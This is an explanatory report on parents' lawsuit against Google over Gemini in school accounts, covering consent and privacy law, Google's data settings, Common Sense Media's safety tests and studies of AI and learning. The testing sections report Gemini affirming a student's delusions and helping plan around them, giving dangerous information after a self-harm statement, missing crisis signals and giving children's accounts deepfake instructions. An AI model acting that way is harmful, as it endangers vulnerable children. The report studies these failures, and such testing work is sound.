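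Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, told Jiang that Gemini was turned off there because the teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it". Yet on 28 August Simon Sharick, a social studies teacher at the school, supervised students as they used the Gemini app for the first time and taught them how to word their requests. Both may be true, because an administrator can turn off the Gemini tab and leave the app on, or allow the app for one group of students. Martin sees the divide as one between students who are learning to use AI and students who merely have it on their phones.

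If the court ordered Google to remove Gemini from its education products altogether, Sharick could not give that lesson on the school's Google accounts. Such an order could also go further than the moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles, which let teachers keep using AI. New York also protects the tools that students with disabilities need. A complete removal would take Gemini from teachers and could affect any assistive tool that relies on it. Schools could replace some of what they lost, as New York has done by choosing five tools from other suppliers, but they would have to find, vet and perhaps pay for the replacements.

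## Parents' objections: consent, privacy and a say in schooling

School districts, not parents, control the settings on student accounts. The eight parents who sued Google object to what they believe Gemini does to children. They also allege that Google turned it on without telling families, and their lawyers argue that parents should have had a say.

### What the parents describe

KQED and Bloomberg each interviewed a plaintiff who wanted to stay anonymous. Bloomberg didn't name the parent's state, so the two outlets may have interviewed the same person.

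The Berkeley parent told KQED that generative AI use in the district's classrooms had grown very quickly over the past year, and objected to "our kids being used as guinea pigs for untested technologies". The parent thinks children learn by working through difficult problems and making mistakes, but Maxwell quotes the parent as saying that schools are handing them "a technology that functions as their brain". On 9 November a local group, Berkeley Unplugged, asked the district for a moratorium on AI tools for students.

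A parent told Bloomberg, in an account that Claims Journal republished, that she had tried to keep her son away from screens but eventually bought a Chromebook because he needed one to do his homework online. She now tries to stop him from relying on AI for schoolwork, and worries about how having to "monitor every single keystroke" would affect their relationship.

Less has come out about the other families. Indianapolis Business Journal, for instance, doesn't describe what happened to the one in Indiana.

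In the two interviews, as Maxwell and Claims Journal report them, the parents describe school software that makes it easy to skip the work and leaves parents to police this at home. Many families would recognise the problem. Neither interview involves a medical emergency or a leak of private data. The problem is much less serious than the complaint's gravest allegations, and the judge may ask whether it is a concrete enough injury to give the parents standing to sue.

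The parents and their lawyers make four objections that don't depend on Gemini giving a child a harmful answer:

- **Nobody asked them.** Advance notice alone would not meet this objection, because a parent who knows about a feature may still be unable to refuse it.
- **One child can't easily opt out.** Google's controls work by group, so a school could in principle put the children of objecting parents in a group without the Gemini tab. It has no equivalent setting for the AI in Search. And if the class is using Gemini for a lesson, a child without it needs something else to do.
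- **Google collects information about their children.** The lawyers list privacy among the harms they allege.
- **Schools lend their authority to a commercial product.** Matthew Bergman, one of the parents' lawyers, calls students "a captive audience of millions of children" in Tech Justice Law's announcement. A ten-year-old who finds Gemini next to an assignment will probably assume that the teacher approves of it.

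### The consent argument

Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law says that parents "deserve to have a say in their child's upbringing, education, and safety". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Parents have a right to direct their children's upbringing and education.
2. The law makes children attend school, and at school they have to use what the school provides.
3. When a school accepts Google's AI, it agrees on the parents' behalf.
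4. The schools' agreement was not free or informed.

If all this is right, no one entitled to decide for these children has properly agreed to their using Google's AI.

The Supreme Court has recognised parents' right to direct their children's education since the 1920s. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), it struck down an Oregon law that would have required nearly all children to attend public schools. But the right mostly protects a parent's choice of school, and courts have been much less willing to let parents overrule what a public school does. In *Littlefield v. Forney* (2001), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the court in Marshall rejected Texas parents' objections to compulsory school uniforms. It asked only whether the policy was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. A district that provides Gemini to help students with their homework would probably pass that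 test.

Parents with religious objections have a stronger right. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, objected to storybooks with LGBTQ characters in elementary school English lessons. The district at first let families opt out, then stopped. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that, while the case continued, the district had to tell the parents before using the books and excuse their children. The majority reasoned that a school burdens parents' religious freedom when its teaching substantially interferes with their children's religious development. The school must then show that its policy serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary.

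A parent with a religious objection to Gemini could try to use *Mahmoud* if a child asked the chatbot whether God exists or whether a relative's marriage is sinful, and the answer contradicted what the family teaches. The parent would still have to show that this interferes substantially with the child's religious upbringing, and a single answer may not be enough. The remedy would also be hard to copy. Montgomery County could warn parents about particular books, but a school can't predict Gemini's answers, so it could only excuse the child from using Gemini altogether.

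*Mahmoud* is little help to parents whose objection isn't religious. News reports of the Google suit describe worries about learning, safety and trust, which the ruling does not cover.

Every state requires children to get an education, but parents can choose a private school or teach their children at home. Many families can't do either, because they can't afford the fees and no parent has time to teach. The majority in *Mahmoud* recognized this and refused to treat the freedom to leave public school as an answer to the parents' objection.

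Students have to attend school, but they can ignore the Gemini tab unless a teacher sets work that needs it. AI Overviews are harder to avoid, so this part of the argument is stronger for Search than for the chatbot.

A district that turned on the Gemini app for its students plainly agreed to its use, but districts did not have to turn on the Gemini tab or the AI in Search. Torney writes that Google's approach "defaults to adoption, rather than permission".

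The parents' complaint is stronger where a school never agreed, because then nobody consented for the child. Google could reply that the districts knew about the AI in Search and kept using the search engine, but this is weak consent if the only alternative was to block it.

Districts could refuse the Gemini app without losing anything else, so it is hard to call their acceptance forced. The pressure comes from Search, and its strength depends on Google's market position.

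There is better evidence that schools lacked information. *Enforcement action improves privacy for children in education* (Hooper, Atabey and Pothong, 2024) found that regulators' work in the Netherlands had improved Google's practices, but that schools still struggled with "complex and opaque data practices and policies". The paper was published before Google opened Gemini to school users of every age, so it is evidence about Google's school software in general. Still, it suggests that a school may sign Google's terms without understanding them.

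Some of the fault may lie with the schools. According to the plaintiff, the Berkeley district reassured families about the Gemini website. If the district knew about the AI in Search at the time, it alone kept that information from parents. If it didn't know, the parents have a better case that Google was responsible.

Even if every premise holds, the consent argument doesn't justify removing Gemini from every school. The usual remedy for missing consent is to ask for it, so a court that accepted the argument could order Google to keep its AI off until a parent agrees. This is close to the milder remedy some reports describe. Removing Gemini entirely would override parents who want their children to use it. To justify that, the plaintiffs would also need to show that Gemini is dangerous or bad for learning.

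Google and the schools also argue that parents already have a say through the school boards they elect. Los Angeles and New York changed their policies after parents campaigned. But a board's decision applies to every family, and parents who lose the vote still have to send their children to school.

### Why a chatbot differs from a textbook

A school doesn't need a parent's permission to hand out a textbook, so why should it need permission for Gemini?

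A federal law called the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires school districts to have a policy that lets parents inspect teaching materials on request, including digital ones. Parents can read a textbook in advance, but Gemini generates a new answer to each question, so trying it out doesn't show them what answers their child will get. Google can also change the model behind Gemini during the school year.

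A chatbot, unlike a textbook, also collects information from the child, who types in questions, drafts and sometimes confidences. Torney writes that once Gemini is on, administrators can't prevent students from using it to discuss personal, emotional or mental health topics. A school that approves Gemini for algebra may find that students also talk to it about their parents' divorce.

A school chooses its teachers, checks their backgrounds and can dismiss them, but it has much less control over Gemini. This is a reason to treat the two differently, even though teachers also say things that parents haven't read in advance and children confide in them too.

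The comparison with ordinary web search is harder for the parents to answer. Search results are unpredictable, and search engines can record what a child looks up, yet schools have let students use them for decades. The Gemini app and AI Mode also let a child hold a long personal conversation, which ordinary search does not. An AI Overview about the causes of the First World War is much closer to an ordinary web page. The case for asking parents is therefore stronger for the conversational products than for the summaries, although schools have found the summaries hardest to avoid.

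### When a school can consent for a parent

Two federal laws deal with students' information, and both leave room for a school to act without asking each parent.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally bars schools from disclosing personal information in a student's records without a parent's written consent. One exception lets schools share records with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in them. Under federal regulations, an outside company can count as a school official if it does a job the school would otherwise use its own employees for, the school directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records, and the company follows FERPA's limits on using and passing on the information.

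Google can plausibly meet the first condition, since a school without Google Classroom would need another way to collect and store homework. Whether the school has direct control is more debatable. A contract can formally give it control, but a school that doesn't know a feature is on can't do much to direct how Google handles the information the feature produces. It is also unclear whether every conversation with a chatbot counts as part of a student's education record.

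The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long advised that a school can consent in the parent's place. The company may then use the information only for the school's educational purposes.

| | FERPA | COPPA |
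|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Schools that receive federal education money | Online services that are aimed at children or know they are collecting a child's information |
| Which students it covers | All ages, with the rights passing from parent to student at 18 | Under 13 |
| What normally needs a parent's consent | Disclosing personal information from education records | Collecting personal information online |
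| How a school can avoid asking each parent | By treating the company as a school official | By consenting for educational purposes only |
| Who enforces it | The Department of Education | The FTC and state attorneys general |

In 2025 the FTC changed its COPPA rule for the first time in over a decade. Companies now need separate consent from parents before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing the information to train AI is not integral. Companies also can't keep children's information indefinitely. Most of these requirements became binding in April 2026.

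The FTC had also proposed writing schools' power to consent into the rule, but it left this out of the final version because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to FERPA. School consent therefore still rests on the FTC's guidance. The FTC didn't withdraw that guidance, but it is less secure than an exception in the rule would be.

At least one court has accepted the practice. In February 2020 New Mexico's attorney general sued Google for collecting students' data through its school software without asking parents. Google replied that it had followed the FTC's guidance by using schools as intermediaries. In September a federal court dismissed the suit, finding that the state had not established a COPPA violation, according to Hunton's *New Mexico AG Suit Against Google Regarding Alleged Violations of COPPA Dismissed*. The ruling doesn't bind the court in Texas, and it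 came years before Gemini.

School consent has limits, however. In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of using children's information for advertising and pushing its own legal duties onto schools. In a case that didn't involve schools, Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle state and federal claims that YouTube had collected information about children under 13 in violation of COPPA.

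The parents can't sue under either law, because Congress left enforcement to public authorities. They could still argue that Google broke some other law by collecting data without valid consent, but Google would probably respond that getting consent was the schools' responsibility. COPPA also doesn't cover 15-year-olds.

### What Google promises about student data

Google divides its school products into core services and additional services. Classroom and Docs are core services, and Google added the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook to that group in 2025. It promises not to show ads in core services or use student information from those services to target ads. It also says it doesn't use students' Gemini conversations on school accounts to train its AI models.

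These promises address some of the parents' fears about data, if Google keeps them. They have some legal force, because the FTC can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice. But they concern what Google does with information after a child has typed it in, and don't give parents a say in whether the child uses Gemini.

Google Search is an additional service. Google's general privacy policy applies to it, although Google says it doesn't use K-12 students' account information to target advertising there either. Google's terms have long required schools to get parents' consent before students under 18 use additional services.

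That requirement could help either side. Some plaintiffs may have signed a form at the start of a school year allowing their child to use Google Search, and Google could produce it in court. The parents could answer that they agreed to a search engine, not a chatbot, and perhaps did so before Google added AI Overviews to Search in 2024. The forms will also differ between districts, which makes it harder to treat millions of families as one class.

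In November, Google began introducing new settings for Search on school accounts. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes two of them:

- **Search Services History** saves what students do while signed in to Search, Maps, Translate and several other services. It can include their searches, AI-written responses, images and files, voice recordings, and their general location.
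- **Personalized Recommendations** uses saved activity from across a student's Google account to tailor results. If a student has searched for science topics before, for example, Search may adjust how it explains a new concept.

Google says the history lets students return to earlier searches during a research project lasting several days, and that it doesn't use this history to train generative AI. Students can delete the history or stop saving it. However, Torney describes the settings as opt-out, including for students under 18, so Google saves the information unless someone objects.

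Administrators can turn off personalised recommendations for students under 18, but this doesn't stop Google from saving their history. To stop it for Google Search, administrators have to turn off the "Search and Assistant" service. Under Google's plan for 2027, doing that would remove Search from school accounts. Unless Google adds another control, a district that wants Search without a saved history will have to rely on each student to change the setting.

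Google lists controls for administrators and for students, but none for parents. This gap supports the parents' complaint more than anything in Google's policy on training AI does. A nine-year-old can decide whether Google keeps a record of their searches, but the child's mother has to ask the school or look over the child's shoulder.

### The earlier suit over student data

EdTech Law Center, one of the legal organisations behind the Marshall suit, was already suing Google over student data. Parents filed *Schwarz v. Google*, a proposed class action, in federal court in San Francisco on 7 April 2025. They accused Google of using its school products to secretly gather information on tens of millions of children, according to Law360's *Schwarz et al v. Google LLC* (2025).

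The parents in *Schwarz* allege that Google tracks students across the internet and creates a "fingerprint" that identifies each child. Government Technology reports that they also accuse Google of exposing the data to criminals, failing to pay children for it, and training children not to value privacy. The complaint refers to "thousands of data points that span a child's life", according to Bloomberg Law, as quoted by the privacy blog PogoWasRight. The parents are suing under federal and California laws against intercepting communications, and under the Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments.

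Google asked the judge to dismiss the case in July 2025. It argued that it didn't need parents' consent because schools had consented, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). It also argued that COPPA overrides the parents' claims under state law. But in *Jones v. Google* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California held that COPPA doesn't block state claims that are consistent with it. Google would have to show that the parents are demanding something COPPA doesn't, such as consent from each parent when COPPA accepts a school's.

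Judge Richard Seeborg was due to take up Google's motion in the week of 20 October 2025, according to Dinzeo (2025). Reports of the Marshall suit don't include his ruling, so it is unclear from them whether *Schwarz* is still active. Any ruling he made on school consent would matter to the Marshall case because Google is likely to make the same argument there, though the Texas judge would be free to disagree with him.

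Similar suits have had mixed results:

- In 2023 a judge in the same federal district dismissed a student's complaint about a Google platform that his school used during the pandemic, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Google LLC's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2023). On a claim under a video privacy law, the judge found that the student hadn't plausibly alleged that Google gave his information to anyone except the school district, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.
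- In March 2025 Judge James Donato let a student-data suit against PowerSchool, another large education technology company, go ahead, as reported by Dworetzky (2025), in *San Francisco federal court allows lawsuit over the privacy of student data*.
- Microsoft has asked a court in Washington State to dismiss a suit by four students over its school products. It argues that they had no reasonable expectation of privacy and that federal law overrides some of their claims, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short*.

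When a judge lets such a case proceed, the parents can demand the company's internal records, which may be the only way to find out what data it collects. The decision doesn't establish that the company misused anyone's data.

### Whether Google has to respect constitutional rights

Jain describes the Marshall suit as "fundamentally" a civil rights case, but constitutional rights mostly protect people from the government. A public school is part of the government, so parents can sue a school district for violating their religious freedom, as they did in *Mahmoud*. Google is a private company, and selling software to a public school doesn't usually subject it to the constitutional limits that apply to the school.

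A court can still treat a private company as part of the state if it does a job that only governments have traditionally done, if the government compels it to act, or if it acts jointly with the government. Education fits the first test poorly because private schools have always existed. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court declined to treat a private school as part of the state when it dismissed staff, even though nearly all its money came from public sources.

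Joint action looks more promising, since the school makes a child sign in and Google then collects the information. But the parents also allege that Google coerced schools into taking its AI, and it is hard to argue that Google both forced the schools and acted as their partner. Suing school districts would avoid this problem, but it would treat the districts as wrongdoers, while the parents' lawyers portray them as victims.

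Jain also says that children deserve a society that values their "mental autonomy", which presumably means the ability to form their own thoughts without a machine steering them or doing the thinking. American courts have not established a general right to mental autonomy that a child could enforce against a company. The Supreme Court protected something similar in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which held that public schools can't force students to salute the flag or recite a pledge. But that case was about a government forcing children to profess a belief, which Gemini doesn't do.

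"Civil rights" may describe the lawyers' motives better than their legal claims, because a private company can be liable for selling a defective product or abusing a monopoly without violating anyone's constitutional rights.

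## Tests of how Google's AI treats children

Most of the public evidence that Google's AI can be unsafe for children comes from Common Sense Media. In January 2026 it rated the Gemini app for schools "High Risk". In July its Youth AI Safety Institute gave AI Overview and AI Mode its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". The testers posed as young users, typed prompts they had chosen and judged the answers. This is a good way to find out whether the AI can fail a child, but it doesn't show how many children it has harmed.

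### The Gemini app on school accounts

Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026) covers the chatbot that students use with a managed account. It describes the kinds of mistakes Gemini made, with examples, but doesn't give failure rates or the number of prompts the testers tried.

The report says the testers covered 13 mental health topics, but it names only 12: ADHD, anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania, mood disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder, psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder, self-harm, substance use and suicide. The missing topic is probably oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of persistent anger and defiance, which the July report lists along with the same 12.

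Gemini could recognise some clear signs of a crisis in a short chat. It did worse when the signs were indirect or scattered through a long conversation, and it missed signs of psychosis, mania and ADHD. In one exchange, Gemini correctly named symptoms of psychosis, then stopped expressing concern when the tester insisted nothing was wrong. In another, it responded well to a statement about self-harm but gave dangerous information in its next answer.

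Some of these failures are more serious than others. Gemini sometimes described symptoms of ADHD as strengths, such as trusting one's gut. That might delay a diagnosis, but a chatbot that told impulsive ten-year-olds they had ADHD would also cause problems. The testers found that Gemini also went along with a student's delusions and even helped to make plans based on them, which is much harder to defend.

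Gemini also gave the same answers to a sixth grader, aged about 11, as to a high school senior, aged about 17. Schools can mark a group of students as under 18, which applies some content filters, but the filters are the same for every age in the group. The answers averaged an 11th-grade reading level, too hard for most students. These findings have become more important since August, when Google brought Gemini into Classroom for students of every age.

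Students could switch from Guided Learning back to the ordinary chatbot whenever they liked, and even within Guided Learning, Gemini would write an essay or complete a worksheet if asked.

Common Sense Media also praised Gemini for being generally accurate on core school subjects, refusing romantic role-play and ending conversations it classified as unsafe. Administrators could read students' chats in Google Vault, an archive, but teachers could not, and the system offered few alerts. The report did not call for schools to ban Gemini, but it advised direct supervision for children aged 6 to 12 and clear rules for teenagers. It said that for now it made more sense for teachers to use Gemini than for students to use it.

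Common Sense Media had already rated two consumer versions of Gemini "High Risk", one for children under 13 and one for teenagers, in *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). The testers think the school version is essentially the consumer chatbot with extra privacy features, so it is unsurprising that the ratings agree.

### AI answers in Google Search

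The July report, Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), is more informative because it gives numbers. Between 19 May and 1 July, the testers ran more than 2,600 interactions on two accounts, one set up for an 11-year-old and the other for a 15-year-old. The younger child's account was supervised through a parent account, and SafeSearch was on for both children. The AI behaved much the same on the two accounts, so the report combines their results.

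The tests used consumer accounts, not school ones, but Google confirmed that the AI in Search is the same for all users, according to The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”*. Some students may get worse answers than the tests found. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search’s AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) reports that Torney, who led the research, said users who aren't signed in might get less appropriate answers. Students search as if signed out when their school has turned off the "Search and Assistant" service.

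For each feature, the testers identified 214 mental health prompts that clearly called for a crisis hotline or a medical referral. AI Overview gave one 58% of the time, missing roughly 90, and AI Mode gave one 77% of the time, missing roughly 49. The institute set its own threshold of 95%, drawing on the standards for human crisis services, and acknowledges that human responders aren't perfect either.

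The results varied a lot by topic:

| Topic | Prompts | AI Overview responded appropriately | AI Mode responded appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clear cases | 214 per feature | 58% | 77% |
| Alcohol and drugs | 30 per feature | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 40 | 38% | 65% |
| Psychosis | 104 | 47% | 89% |
| Mania | 32 | 11% | Not given |
| Suicide, explicit statements | Not given | 71% | 96% for suicide overall |
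| Suicide, indirect statements | Not given | About 50% | 96% for suicide overall |

Some of these percentages are based on few prompts. The alcohol and drug results, which also appear in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026), differ by only four prompts out of 30. The mania figure can't be a share of all 32 prompts, since three would be 9% and four would be 13%, so the testers may have scored only some of them.

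AI Overview missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and about half of the indirect ones. Common Sense Media describes the missed explicit statements as being as explicit as the others, but its example refers to a suicide note by a slang term that many adults wouldn't recognise either. AI Mode scored 96%, above the institute's threshold. The report's "fail" for Google on suicide comes from AI Overview.

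Two exchanges show the difference between AI Overview and AI Mode. In the first, a tester hinted at suicide while asking how a parent could get into the tester's email account later. AI Overview explained the account settings and offered no help with the crisis. In the second, a tester who had been searching for extreme ways to lose weight asked about a mark on their hand. AI Overview suggested common skin conditions. AI Mode connected the mark with the earlier searches, identified it as a possible sign of an eating disorder and urged the tester to get emergency care.

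AI Overview told a tester that it was normal to feel better after vomiting, and both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that closed in 2023. The two features also gave children's accounts instructions for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

AI Mode completed all 180 homework tasks the testers gave it, half of them sets of maths problems and half humanities essays. Torney told Klein that it gave none of the "pushback" that the Gemini app sometimes gives. This doesn't prove that students learned less, but schools would not want their own laptops to complete homework on request.

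The features were fairly reliable on facts. The testers rated 92% of the history answers adequate or better, though 43% of repeated questions got materially different answers. Both features also turned down romantic advances and encouraged lonely users to seek human company.

Strengths like these couldn't improve the overall rating, because the institute doesn't average its scores. It considers how severe and how likely a harm is, and it counted the lack of an off switch against Google. It rated the Gemini app less harshly partly because schools and parents can turn it off. The ratings therefore reflect each product's controls as well as the quality of its answers. If Google lets schools turn Search off in 2027, Search's rating could improve even if the AI's answers to children in crisis stay the same.

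The worst rating is for Search. The July tests did not include the Gemini app, and neither report covers the Gemini tab that appeared in Classroom in August.

### Google's reply

In a statement printed in McNeal (2026), *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*, Google said the July report relied on a few "ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike the searches people really make. Google also said it couldn't reproduce or verify many of the responses and that its own testing had produced better ones. It did not publish those tests with its reply, so outsiders can't compare them with the report's.

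The word "contrived" fits some of the prompts better than others. A maths worksheet is something a student might give to AI Mode. The mental health prompts are more artificial, since the testers wrote many of them to see whether the AI would detect a hidden warning. But troubled teenagers do speak indirectly, and a test that used only plain requests for help would miss the hard cases. The institute compares its work to car crash tests, which also use artificial conditions.

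AI answers change from one run to the next, however, so tests of them are less repeatable than car crash tests. The testers' own material contains two accounts of how AI Overview responded when a tester claimed to be on a secret mission for the FBI. According to the text of the July report, it gave no answer, but Grabenstein quotes it wishing the tester luck and offering to help with planning. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers entered the prompt more than once.

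Google's failure to reproduce an answer is weak evidence that the testers never saw it. Google may also have tried some prompts after fixing the responses. The institute sent Google a draft before publication, and Google said it had made changes to address some of the prompts. The dispute would be easier to settle if the institute and Google each published every prompt and response from their tests, with dates.

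Google also said that people usually ask follow-up questions and that its AI carries over the context, according to The Star's *Google search AI poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to kids, report finds* (2026). This is a reasonable defence of AI Mode but a much weaker one of AI Overview, which generates a fresh response to each search. Although a student can now continue from an AI Overview into AI Mode, a child who gets a bad first answer may not.

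Google's best argument, which it made to Klein, is that many queries did not clearly signal a crisis and that assuming one could be harmful. It also said it had worked with mental health experts on how best to direct people to suitable help. The institute replies in its report that offering crisis resources to somebody who doesn't need them does no harm. The two reviews it cites, however, are about asking people whether they have suicidal thoughts. Their findings on that question are reassuring, but they are only indirect evidence about showing a hotline to a child who wanted help with an email account.

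The report also gives no rate for unnecessary referrals. A search engine that displayed a hotline after every query would score 100% on the institute's measure, but students would presumably learn to ignore the hotline. Missing a suicidal child is far worse than showing a hotline to a child who is fine, so Google should accept many false alarms. The number needed to reach 95% can't be calculated from the published scores.

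### From a failed test to a harmed child

The July tests provide evidence only about how often the AI gives bad answers to prompts worded by testers. To estimate from those results how often bad answers harm real children, you would need to know at least how many students type something like the test prompts, how often the AI fails when students use their own words, and how often a bad answer changes what happens next.

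Of 1,000 statements about suicide, each made to AI Overview by a different student, the AI would miss about 290 if they resembled the explicit prompts and about 500 if they resembled the indirect ones. Nobody outside Google knows which type is closer to real use, or whether 1,000 is a reasonable number to assume. Not every miss would cause harm, because some students would already be getting help and others would have ignored a hotline, but for a few a referral might have been crucial.

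In a rough calculation, the institute applies the American suicide rate to Google's 270 million US users, which gives about 38,000 deaths a year. It suggests that even a 95% detection rate could mean 1,900 missed signals. That figure is 5% of 38,000, so it counts one relevant search for every person who died, although the institute refers only to a "meaningful fraction". The calculation supports a high standard, but it includes adults and isn't an estimate of harm to students.

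The tests also don't show what a child would have seen without the AI, because the July report doesn't score Google's ordinary results on the same prompts. In one widely reported case, a tester described feeling like a burden to their family, and AI Mode returned only a list of links, including forums where people discussed suicidal thoughts. The AI should have offered help, but the links came from the web, and a court order removing the AI could leave them in place.

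Reports of the tests have sometimes failed to distinguish what happened to testers from harm to real children. *Google Search AI Features Pose Harm to Children, Report Finds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD database, says that use of Google's AI has "directly led to harm", although the July report describes what happened to testers. The suit over the 13-year-old girl, *Emma v. Google*, alleges harm to a real child, but no court has yet tested that allegation.

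Some students probably say such things to AI. In a survey cited by Common Sense Media, 37% of tweens and teens had used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems. The survey covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many did so with Google's products or on a school account.

Better evidence may come from research on actual use. In July, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center began working with the institute to study how AI affects young people's lives, according to the center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (2026). Google could answer some questions sooner from its own records, but it publishes no safety data by age for these features. School districts could also examine a sample of Gemini chats through Google Vault, if they could protect students' privacy.

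A school can reasonably decide that an AI that misses so many clear warnings in a test is unsuitable for nine-year-olds, even without evidence that it has hurt anyone, just as it might refuse a bus that failed an inspection. But the parents' lawyers allege that Google's products have already injured children, and the test results alone don't establish that.

### Who pays for the testing

Some of Google's competitors help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute. When the institute launched in May 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as industry-related funders; the other funders included wealthy individuals and the Walton Family Foundation. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees of its funders from its board of advisers. The board includes John Giannandrea, a former head of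 search and AI at Google.

The Gemini report, dated 9 January, came out before the institute existed, but Common Sense Media was already working with OpenAI on legislation. That same day, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two organisations would jointly support a California ballot measure on children's AI safety.

These ties are a reason to examine the methods carefully, and the institute was right to disclose its funding in the July report. Its funders don't seem to have received uniformly favorable treatment. Common Sense Media has rated OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 "high risk", the same as Gemini for schools, and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. A biased tester could still choose harder prompts for one company than for another, which is another reason to publish all the prompts.

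### Other tests and later changes

No group independent of Common Sense Media appears to have repeated either test. The closest to outside support is an assessment of four major chatbots that Common Sense Media carried out with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, which works on mental health and technology. They concluded that the chatbots posed an "unacceptable" risk when teenagers used them for mental health support, as the California School Boards Association reported in *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health*. This suggests that Gemini's problems are common to the technology. That doesn't excuse Google, but a school that replaced Gemini with another general chatbot might not make its students any safer.

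A separate study, not about children, found factual errors in AI Overviews. According to Supercar Blondie's *Google responds to study suggesting millions of its AI Overviews are actually*, Google objected that the study didn't reflect what people search for, much as it had objected in July. Google may be right both times, but only Google has the data to prove it.

When the institute published the July report, it had not checked the fixes Google said it had made. It asked Google to retest the features every three months and publish the results, to make AI Overview take earlier searches into account, as AI Mode does, and to show a standard box of verified crisis resources instead of generating a new answer each time. The last request looks especially practical because Google already shows such a box for some searches.

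The institute also wanted Google to turn off the AI in Search by default for minors and give schools a separate switch for it. These requests go further than Google's plan for 2027.

The planned Guided Learning version of Search could make it harder for students to get it to do their homework, particularly if they can't switch back to the ordinary chat on a school account. But Gemini wrote whole essays in its own Guided Learning mode in January, so schools would be wise to try the new version with a few real assignments before relying on it. They should also check how it responds to a student in distress, which Google has said much less about in its Guided Learning announcements.

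## Evidence on whether AI helps or harms learning

The parents allege that Google's AI stunts learning by doing students' work for them. Google says it aims to build understanding and critical thinking. Controlled studies lend some support to both. In one trial, high school students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot later scored lower when working without it than students who had never had it, while a version that held back the answers did little or no harm. In another, run by Google and a partner, students who used Gemini as a tutor learned more than their peers. The suit is about years of general access to Gemini on school devices, starting for some children at about age five, which none of these studies tested.

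### Three meanings of "learning"

Arguments about AI and learning often run together three outcomes:

- How well students do while they have the AI. A mark for homework measures this if the student used AI to do it.
- What students can do afterwards without it, as in a closed-book exam.
- How students think and work in the long run, such as whether they persist with a hard problem or check a claim before believing it.

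Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* reports that students often do better while using AI, but the gains don't consistently carry over to what they can do independently. For example, a student who copies Gemini's answers to ten equations could get full marks on the homework but may be no better at solving equations. It's also impossible to tell from one evening's homework whether the student is losing the patience to try.

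The parents' allegation is mainly about the second and third outcomes, so a study that tests students while they still have the chatbot doesn't show whether it is true.

### The trial in Turkey

The best-known evidence on the parents' side is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. The study involved nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details of the design.

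About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. One group of classes had textbooks and notes. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had given GPT Tutor the correct answer to each problem and the mistakes students commonly make.

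Adding the estimated effects to the first group's averages gives these scores out of 100:

| Group | Practice, with AI if assigned | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, or 48%, and lowered exam scores by 5.4 points. Press reports usually give the exam loss as 17%, which is a percentage of the 32.1-point baseline, not a drop of 17 points. Given the study's margin of error, the true loss could plausibly be between about 1 and 10 points.

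Education researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, to compare results across different tests. The loss from GPT Base was about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to roughly the 42nd percentile.

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than students who had used only books. A company could have made the tool look very successful by reporting only the practice scores.

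Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base lowered exam scores because students simply copied its answers. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?" Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students wrong methods, but its reasoning errors did not clearly affect scores on the matching exam questions.

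This explanation matters because newer models make far fewer mistakes. Google's AI Mode, for example, completed every homework task in Common Sense Media's tests. A more accurate chatbot is less likely to mislead a student but more useful to copy from, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

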